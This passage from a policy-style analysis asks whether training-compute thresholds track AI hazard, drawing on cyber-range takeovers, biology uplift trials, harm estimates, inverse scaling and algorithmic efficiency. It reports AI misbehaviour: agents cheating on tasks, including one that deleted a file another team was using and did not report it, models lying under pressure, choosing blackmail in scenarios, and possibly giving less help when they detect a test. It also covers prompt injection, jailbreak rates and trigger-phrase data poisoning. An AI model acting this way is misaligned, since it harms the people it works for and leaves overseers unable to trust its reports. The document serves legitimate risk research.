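| 10^27 | 100% | 84% | 69% |

In the middle column, no scale separates harmless models from dangerous ones. A rule that starts at 10^26 FLOP would miss models that help up to a sixth of the actors, and one that starts at 10^27 would miss models that help most of them. The share of actors helped rises smoothly with compute, but not in a straight line as in LNT. It is about 0.1% at 10^25, grows more than a hundredfold by 10^26, and then grows about fivefold by 10^27.

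Whether hazard looks like a threshold therefore depends on how much the actors differ. If nearly all of them lack the same thing, a model becomes useful to them at about the same level of capability, and the curve is close to a step. The number of actors also matters. If a model helps 2% of a million would-be fraudsters, it helps 20,000 people, and nobody would notice when the first of them got useful help. If only 20 groups want to make a biological weapon and a model has a 2% chance of helping each, it would more likely than not help none of them.

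### Breaking into simulated companies

The best public evidence on long chains of steps comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company and divides the attack into 32 steps. With a budget of up to 100 million tokens per run, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and never finished in ten attempts. Two months later, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three times out of ten. Mythos Preview finished six times out of ten in a later evaluation, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 22 steps and finished twice.

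There are too few runs to establish the paper's claim that the move from no finished runs to some is a genuine change of regime. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that averages 16 steps would finish about 21% of its runs, and one that averages 22 would finish about 46%. At 21%, ten runs in a row would fail about one time in eleven. So a fairly gradual improvement could have produced these results. The steps were not equally hard, however. Researchers found two stages of the attack where models tended to get stuck.

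The results on AISI's next test are harder to explain that way. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The network had taken five months to build, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's authority on computer security, had reviewed its design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. AISI's chief executive said that the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

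The test favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show how the public versions will behave. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A real company's network with alert defenders would be harder to take over. These conditions weaken any claim about real attacks more than the contrast between the models.

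Success rates also can't show further improvement once they reach 100%. Both Astra models succeeded in every run, but the median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore attack about two and a half times as many networks with the newer model.

Other tests of the same generation of models show a smaller change. The security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware, and on CyScenarioBench, which tests attacks from start to finish. The table combines the results in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* with those from AISI's network.

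| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy (finished runs) | 0% | 100% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |

Zero Energy is a single network, so a model either has the required capability or doesn't. FrontierCyber has many targets, each with its own weakest step, and averaging over them smooths the curve, just as averaging over many attackers does. Real-world networks are numerous and vary in quality, so the total hazard from hacking probably grows more like the FrontierCyber scores than the Zero Energy result. Those scores still roughly doubled or more between the two models, and the elite challenges may have another threshold that no model in the comparison has reached.

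Not every new model brings a rise that large. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found, and that each success cost about the same or slightly more with the newer model. On these tests, the amount of new hazard varied widely from one generation to the next.

### How far Mythos Preview left the trend

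Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it considered the model a leap in hacking ability. To check this, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and compared models with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

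A seven-month lead matters more when capabilities are growing quickly. AISI measures progress by the length of task, in human expert time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Its estimate the previous November was 8 months. At the faster rate, a seven-month lead would correspond to tasks about 2.8 times as long. This conversion is rough because the two groups use different measures, but it suggests a large step above the trend rather than a complete break from earlier progress.

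Most of the benchmarks in the index measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. The evidence on finding new flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after some of the organisations had begun using Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million of free use to the project, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In the code of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the advance in exploiting flaws was clearly large, but that the advance in finding them on a fixed budget remains uncertain. So even within hacking, one model can be well ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws and perhaps near it in finding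 them.

By September 2026, software makers had been issuing security patches at record rates for months, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access, and none of the weaknesses they exploited was new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). They gained speed, scale and persistence at lower cost. This fits the mixed-actor argument that models can increase harm by helping many ordinary attackers with familiar jobs, well before those attackers can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did to AISI's network. A test of the hardest attacks can therefore miss this earlier hazard.

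Within a week of that report, the NCSC also commented on the other end of the scale, describing the Zero Energy result in the title of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

### Do models help novices with biology?

The weakest-step argument should be strongest in biology, because a model can explain a procedure but can't yet supply materials or hands-on skill. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* divides making and using a biological weapon into six stages and finds that existing tests mostly cover the stages that depend on information. Models have improved steadily on those stages. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, rose from about 30% for GPT-4o to about 52% for GPT-5.5, while expert virologists average about 22%.

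Two studies published in early 2026 tested whether such knowledge makes novices more capable, with very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-related problems to solve at a computer. Some novices could use AI models and the internet, and others only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without AI had results on four of the sets, and the novices with models outperformed them on three.

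*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) studied the question in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on tasks that resemble parts of the work of producing a virus. Four of those with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of those who had only the internet (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful.

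With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real effect on completion. The results for individual tasks are more informative. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. In a pooled analysis, models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so models may have slightly reduced the chance of success or substantially increased it. A 1.4-fold increase at one step is modest, but the same increase at each of three steps in a chain would make overall success about 2.7 times as likely.

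The two studies are compatible because novices can get much better at answering questions and still fail at laboratory work, just as models A to C in the invented example got much better at four steps without finishing the project. The laboratory trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn many novices into competent virologists in a few weeks, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much more capable.

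The tests that come closest to a full attack plan also give mixed results. A 2024 exercise by RAND, a research organisation, found no significant difference in viability between plans that teams wrote with AI models and plans written with the internet alone. Anthropic later compared the protocols that people produced with and without its models. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The second figure was just below 2, the level the company had set in advance as a warning sign. Its next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful and made more critical errors. Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance. Recent models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then give less help than they could, which is another possible explanation for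 the fall.

Researchers disagree about how long practical skill will remain an obstacle. Brent and McKelvey argued in 2025 that models can already guide a user through laboratory work that supposedly depends on experience. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* accepts that the physical and practical stages are the main constraint at present, but expects laboratory automation and specialised biological design tools to weaken it, and advises regulators to treat any reassurance as temporary. If these tools remove an obstacle that nearly all novices share, the novices' thresholds will be close together, and the hazard could rise much faster than it has so far.

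### From test scores to expected harm

Neither a finished run nor a better protocol is itself a harm. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, and note that estimates for rare catastrophes tend to give a very broad range instead of a clear line. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* attempts the conversion anyway for hacking, where there are at least data on past losses. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime would cost the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divides this among ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing to national-scale sabotage, and for each kind calculates

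added harm = added attempts × probability of success × loss per success

For phishing, the paper assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI and 20% more with a public model at the level of Mythos Preview. If 12% of the additional attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion. For ransomware attacks on large companies, it assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, 10% more with it, and a loss of $4 million per success. It takes the probability of success directly from the cyber range, where Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs. At 60%, the added harm is $12 billion.

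Data theft from large companies follows the same rule and adds another $6 billion. The other eight kinds of attack don't depend on the range at all. The whole calculation for a public model therefore reduces to

added harm ≈ $49.9 billion + $30 billion × share of runs finished

A model that never finishes the range adds $49.9 billion a year in expected harm, GPT-5.5, which finishes two runs out of ten, adds $55.9 billion, and Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion. Expected harm is therefore 36% higher for Mythos Preview than for a model that never finishes, although the difference on the range looks like a jump from nothing. About three-quarters of Mythos Preview's total comes from low-skill, high-volume crimes such as phishing and email fraud.

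That result follows from the paper's assumptions. The paper holds the added harm from simple crimes fixed whatever the model can do, so its formula gives GPT-4o the same $49.9 billion as Claude Opus 4.6, even though GPT-4o averaged fewer than two steps on the range. The formula therefore can't show whether hazard falls smoothly or suddenly among weaker models. The paper acknowledges that its inputs are weak and labels them as its authors' own illustrative estimates, which they adjusted so that the ten baseline figures would add up to $500 billion.

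One of its internal checks also fails by a wide margin. Multiplying expert estimates for each step of an attack on a large company gives a success rate of 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% from the range. Using the lower rate would reduce the added harm from $68 billion to about $52 billion. The range may be easier to attack than a real company, or the experts may have underrated the model. The paper does not resolve the discrepancy. It also leaves out any help AI gives defenders.

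The calculation is more useful for comparing hazard with exposure. The paper multiplies the total by a factor for who can use the model. The added harm doubles to $135.8 billion if anyone can download it, which is more than 400 times the $0.32 billion estimated if only vetted customers can use it. These factors are also guesses, but they would have to be very far off for the difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview to matter more than the difference between open and vetted access.

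The paper gives no number for biology because sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that nobody knows how many to expect in a year, how often they would succeed or how many people they would kill. Experts can estimate the probability of each step, but they have no past attacks to check their estimates against. The paper's formula still shows that the next thing to measure is whether models help with the physical stages of an attack.

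### Ordering models by date

The largest gap in this evidence is training compute, which developers rarely publish for their leading models. Most of these results therefore order models by release date, not scale. GPT-6 Astra is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol and far better at taking over a network, but it is unclear from the comparison how much more compute OpenAI used to train it, or how much of the gain came from better data and methods. Without those numbers, nobody can tell how the jump fits the relationship between compute and hazard that a compute threshold assumes.

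Epoch AI measured Mythos Preview's lead in time, at seven months. If training compute grows about fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimated, it multiplies by about 2.2 in seven months. If the trend in hacking ability came from compute alone, a developer could have produced the whole lead by using about 2.2 times the expected compute. The trend probably had other causes too, in which case the same lead would have needed either more compute than that or some other improvement.

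Informed outsiders disagree about how far model size explains Claude Mythos's capabilities. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thinks the model is roughly what its larger size and the passage of time would predict, even though its hacking ability had become dangerous. The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) credits reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training program rewards success, and suggests that neither a larger pre-training run nor a research breakthrough was the main cause. A compute threshold would have been a reasonable guide to the new hazard if the first account is right, but could have missed much of it if the second is.

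## Can hazard fall as models grow?

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that larger models are at least as dangerous as smaller ones. If hormesis held for AI, that assumption would be false over part of the range, because society would suffer less harm with small models than with none.

Hormesis would mean that small models reduce harm on balance compared with having no model. Larger models make fewer mistakes of some kinds, but that only shows how models compare with each other. Models of every size have good uses, but whether they reduce harm on balance depends on their bad uses too. Hazard could also be non-monotonic, changing direction somewhere as scale increases, even if no model reduces harm on balance. That would still be a problem for a scale threshold, which might exempt models more hazardous than some of those it covers.

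### Popular falsehoods

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) found an early sign that larger models could be worse. They wrote 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and put them to several families of models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. The largest models were generally the least truthful. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied only "You smash a mirror", which is true but useless, and the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

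The likely reason is that training rewards a model for predicting what people write, and people often repeat the superstition. Larger models did better on questions that had the same wording but didn't involve a misconception.

The scoring favoured small models, because "No comment" counted as truthful. The best performer, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged accuracy, gave true answers 58% of the time, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. For a human volunteer, the figures were 94% and 87%. The researchers had also dropped many questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which biased the test against it. Neither problem explains the whole trend, since it also appeared in other model families and in a multiple-choice version where models couldn't avoid the question.

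It didn't last, however. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of 0.83 between training compute and multiple-choice TruthfulQA scores among chat models. Across the whole range of scale, then, this fault first grew and later shrank, which is the opposite of a hormetic curve, where harm first falls and then rises.

### Tasks that larger models failed

*Inverse scaling* means that performance on a task gets worse as models grow. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to find more cases, with prizes of up to $100,000 (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023). They tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind that ranged from about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. They received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000, but no submission met their criteria for a higher prize.

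A year earlier, while the contest results were still coming out, Wei, Kim and colleagues had run the winning tasks on Google's PaLM (*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, 2022). The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest.

| Task | What the model has to do | Performance as PaLM grows |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its errors | Falls, then rises |
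| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different word | Falls, then rises |
| Modus Tollens | Recognise a valid logical argument | Falls, then rises |
| NeQA | Answer questions that contain "not" | Falls, then rises |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Falls, then rises |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Falls, then rises |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve a problem after a misleading example | Rises |
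| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Falls |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Falls |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds new information | Falls |
| Prompt Injection | Copy out a command without obeying it | Falls |

Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier task that distracts models from it. One NeQA question asks for the missing word in "A beagle is not a type of ___", with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. A small model guesses and is right half the time. A medium-sized model associates beagles with dogs, ignores the "not", and does worse than guessing. A large enough model accounts for the "not". When the researchers put one solved example in the prompt, performance on the four tasks at the bottom of the table also became flat or U-shaped as models grew.

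Small models did well on some tasks for reasons unrelated to skill. The correct answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so a model that always outputs "Yes" scores 100%. Scores often recovered only partly at larger scale, and the largest PaLM model frequently did no better than the smallest. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens, but on Memo Trap it scored below chance and worse than every GPT-3 model.

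Prompt Injection is the only winning task where the fault followed a hormetic shape, falling and then rising as models grew. Models improved up to about 10^21 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-2, because they were learning to copy text. Larger models then began to follow commands hidden in the text. But the smallest models failed because they couldn't do the task at all. Without a model there is no risk of hijacking, so adding a model of any size can't lower that risk.

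Models from late 2026 resist this kind of attack much better, though not completely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security startup's public record of safety tests, includes a November 2026 contest in which people tried to make 24 models break their rules. Their success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 0.3% success rate still has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes a different kind of inverse scaling, in which models become less accurate on certain new tasks as they spend more computation on an answer.

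### Which safety scores follow scale?

A few trick questions can't show how safety in general changes with scale, so Ren, Basart and colleagues compared many safety benchmarks with both training compute and a general capability score derived from 12 ordinary benchmarks. They used rank correlations, which measure only how consistently a higher place in one ranking goes with a higher place in the other. A value of +1 would mean that more compute always went with a safer score, and −1 that it always went with a less safe one. The table gives some of their results for the 21 chat models whose compute they could estimate.

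| What a high score means | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|
| Avoids popular falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | +0.83 |
| Recognises moral considerations (ETHICS) | +0.82 |
| Shows less social stereotyping (CrowS-Pairs) | +0.03 |
| Resists human-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards) | −0.15 |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Knows less that is relevant to chemical weapons | −0.83 |
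| Knows less that is relevant to cyberattacks | −0.86 |
| Knows less that is relevant to biological weapons | −0.91 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely followed general capability, so a developer could present a merely larger model as a safer one. The last three rows come closest to measuring hazard, and their correlations with capability are too strong for measured hazard to dip much as capability grows. A correlation near zero would be harder to interpret, because it could reflect either a U-shaped relation or none. But these rows measure only knowledge, using multiple-choice tests, and a model can know how a weapon works and still refuse to explain it. *Safetywashing* concludes that greater capability makes models more truthful and also more useful for weapons, so they don't necessarily become safer.

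*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy. It asked models neutral questions to establish what they believed, then pressured them to say something else, for example by requesting a misleading press statement. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of +0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The scoring may explain part of the negative correlation, because MASK doesn't count a model as lying when it has no consistent belief to contradict. Suppose a small model has beliefs about 40% of the questions and lies about half of those, while a large one has beliefs about 90% and lies about 40% of those. The small model would lie on 20% of all questions and the large one on 36%, even though the large one lies less often when it has a belief.

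Later work found a weaker link between capability and unsafe behavior. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models chose blackmail or leaked information in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, more capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. Adding 19 more models changed the correlation to −0.16, a shift small enough to be due to chance. Among models from the same developer, the correlation averaged −0.14. More capable models tended to resist jailbreaks better, with a correlation of +0.34 across all 40 models.

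The same paper shows that a small sample can mislead. Two of its safety measures seemed to conflict in a sample of seven models (−0.64), but the conflict disappeared when the sample grew to 18 (+0.02).

### Large and small models from one family

Comparing models within a family removes some differences between developers. Wang and colleagues ran AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful multi-step tasks with software tools when asked, and InjecAgent, which tests whether a model follows instructions planted in the material it reads. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. OpenAI and Amazon don't publish the sizes of these models, but the names indicate their order by size.

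| Family, smaller to larger | AgentHarm | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1: 8B, 70B | 0.89, 0.78 | 0.32, 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1: nano, mini, full | 0.42, 0.51, 0.60 | 0.94, 0.87, 0.87 |
| GPT-4o: mini, full | 0.31, 0.47 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Amazon Nova: Lite, Pro | 0.76, 0.75 | 0.88, 0.60 |

Model size has no consistent effect on safety. On AgentHarm, the larger Llama was less safe, the larger OpenAI models were safer, and the two Nova models were about the same. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so the small Llama may have scored well because it couldn't complete the tasks. That can't explain the GPT-4.1 results, where more capable models completed less of the harmful work, probably because they refused more often. The researchers ran each model only once, so small differences mean little. But Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.39, half the score of the equally large Llama 3.1 70B. That gap is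 more than three times the gap between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, also finds that safety and capability are only partly linked. Fine-tuning for safe behaviour made models less vulnerable than gains in capability alone would predict.

Model size seems to matter very little when training data is poisoned. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues planted documents that made models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. An attacker therefore needs to poison a much smaller share of the training data for a large model than for a small one. The planted behaviour was harmless,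 and a more dangerous one might scale differently.

### Cheating

In December 2026, Gray Swan published how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

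These results do not establish that smaller models cheat more. Google uses the name Flash for its faster, cheaper models, but Gray Swan lists no sizes. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash also have different developers, who used different data, practice tasks and methods for discouraging bad behaviour, and any of these could account for the gap. Even two Google models from the same month and generation were far apart, with Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%.

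Other tests suggest that training is the main cause. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model sometimes tried to cheat at hacking exercises, and the rate showed no clear trend with capability. AISI thinks training techniques substantially shape the behaviour. The wording of the task matters too. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 hacking problems with and without warnings. A detailed list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when warned.

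OpenAI's recent models may show how fast the rate can change. According to Forkast, the evaluation group METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested before. Gray Swan's figure for GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, is 1.1%. The tests differ, so it is unclear how much of the difference is real improvement. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. However, it cautions that models sometimes recognise a test, which limits what such results prove.

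Hazard can rise even as the rate of cheating falls. AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow with capability even if the rate stays the same, because more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage. For example, if one model cheats in 8% of runs and does one unit of damage each time, while a larger model cheats in 0.8% of runs and does 50 units each time, the expected damage per run rises from 0.08 to 0.4 units.

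### Do defenders benefit first?

Hormesis is most plausible in computer security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that developers must weigh the benefits to defenders, since many hacking abilities are dual-use. Hormesis would require those benefits to outweigh the help to attackers at small scale but be outweighed by it at large scale.

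This could happen because fixing a flaw often requires only finding it, while an attacker also has to turn it into a working attack. Take a program with ten flaws and a small model that finds each one 20% of the time, but can exploit a flaw it has found only 1% of the time. The program's owner can use it to find and fix two flaws on average, which human hackers might otherwise have used. An attacker with the same model breaks in about 2% of the time. If a larger model finds half the flaws and can exploit half of those, the owner fixes five, but the attacker breaks in 94% of the time, or 74% if the owner has patched first. (These numbers are invented, and they treat each flaw as independent.)

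In fraud, small models might help criminals before they help anyone else, because a scammer needs only a persuasive message, which a fairly weak model can write. Better spam filters would offset some of this.

Defence appeared to come first in 2026, when record numbers of security patches came months before the rise in AI-assisted attacks. That order partly reflects who had access, because Anthropic had deliberately given Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders early. Some attackers used cheap open models, which were probably weaker than Mythos Preview. If so, defenders were making repairs with a stronger model than those attackers were using, which is the opposite of what hormesis predicts.

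None of these studies includes the comparison that hormesis needs, which is between small models and no model. An experiment could supply it for hacking. A developer would train one kind of model in several sizes, and researchers would give each size to teams of attackers and defenders working on copies of the same network, with equal time and money. Other teams would work without any model. For each size,

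net harm = damage when both sides have the model − damage when neither side has it

Hormesis predicts a negative result for small models and a positive one for large models. If the result were positive from the smallest useful model upward, hacking would not support hormesis. If it were still negative at the largest size, larger models would be making networks safer, at least when attackers and defenders get them at the same time.

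## How far can hazard change while training compute stays the same?

Models trained with the same compute can differ in hazard because their developers used different data and methods, as with the two Llama models of the same size that scored very differently on AgentHarm. The ability of models trained at a fixed compute threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, also keeps rising as methods improve.

### Falling training needs

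*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies three rates in that range to an ability that took 10^26 FLOP when a model first reached it.

| Yearly fall | Compute needed after one year (FLOP) | After three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
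| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^23 | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

Even at the slowest rate, the training compute needed for an ability that first appeared at the American threshold falls below the EU threshold in just over two years. At the fastest rate, 60-fold, it would fall below GPT-2's training compute within three years. That is hard to believe, and the 60-fold rate comes from only about two years of data, so it shouldn't be extended that far.

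*Effective compute* is an attempt to correct for the drift. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter by the researcher Anson Ho, defines it as

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If this year's methods need a tenth of the compute that last year's did, a training run of 10^25 FLOP today has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP in last year's terms. A threshold set in effective compute would therefore stay at roughly the same level of ability as methods improve. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than the raw count, but much harder to measure, because someone has to work out how efficient a developer's methods are, and that may differ between coding and biology.

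### Why the estimates differ twentyfold

The 3-fold estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study found the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a fall of about 2.7-fold a year. The estimate leaves out everything developers do after pre-training.

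The 60-fold estimate includes later training and measures how quickly other developers catch up. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them. The slope of the line is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score. Catching up is easier than leading, because followers know the ability is possible and can train on the leader's outputs.

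Scher's slopes ranged from 2-fold a year at one score to 30,000-fold at another, and some were based on only two or three models. Their weighted average on a logarithmic scale is about 60-fold, and their median is 16-fold. One critic objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 used a lot of compute for their ability, which made later models look too efficient. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44-fold and the median didn't change. The critic withdrew that objection but still doubted the method. The critic also forecast that the compute needed to reach one score would fall about 13-fold over the following year, so the two disagreed less than their argument suggested. Overall, Scher expects a 20-fold fall a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

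Such slopes are unreliable when the models were released close together. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

The estimate also depends on the statistical method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes the fall in compute needed for a fixed ability from the rise in ability at fixed compute. Its main method gives a 6-fold yearly fall in compute, a simpler regression gives 20-fold, and direct comparison of models gives about 10-fold, with individual results from 2-fold to 400-fold. The main method falsely assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Ho, who also worked on this estimate, reports a colleague's argument that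 the assumption could make it as much as nine times too high. Ho's best guess is now 10-fold a year, counting all training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

### Methods that work better at scale

Experiments suggest that a better method can save a larger factor of compute in a large run than in a small one, but effective compute is calculated as if the factor were the same in both. *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, so its advantage grew about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute.

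*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) extrapolates its experimental results to 10^23 FLOP and estimates a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, two changes account for 88% of that gain: the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and the discovery by Hoffmann and colleagues that developers should train smaller models on more text. If this is right, much of what looked like steady invention was two old ideas producing larger gains as developers used more compute. Small training runs would then have gained much less than large ones, and applying a single yearly rate to all runs would overstate the change for small ones. However, the largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude.

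Better data probably explains much of the rest. At 10-fold a year, efficiency would have improved a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but their designs aren't different enough to account for that. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web pages to text that they had filtered, stripped of duplicates and partly written with other models, aimed at the tasks they cared about. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper by the AI developer Cohere that is critical of compute thresholds, points out that Llama 3 8B beat Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters. Llama came out seven months after Falcon and took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train, compared with about 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. These estimates apply the rule of thumb for training compute to the amounts of text that the developers reported.

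### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The student learns from worked answers instead of learning the same skill from ordinary text. Its training compute usually excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so the figure is low for what the student can do. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute.

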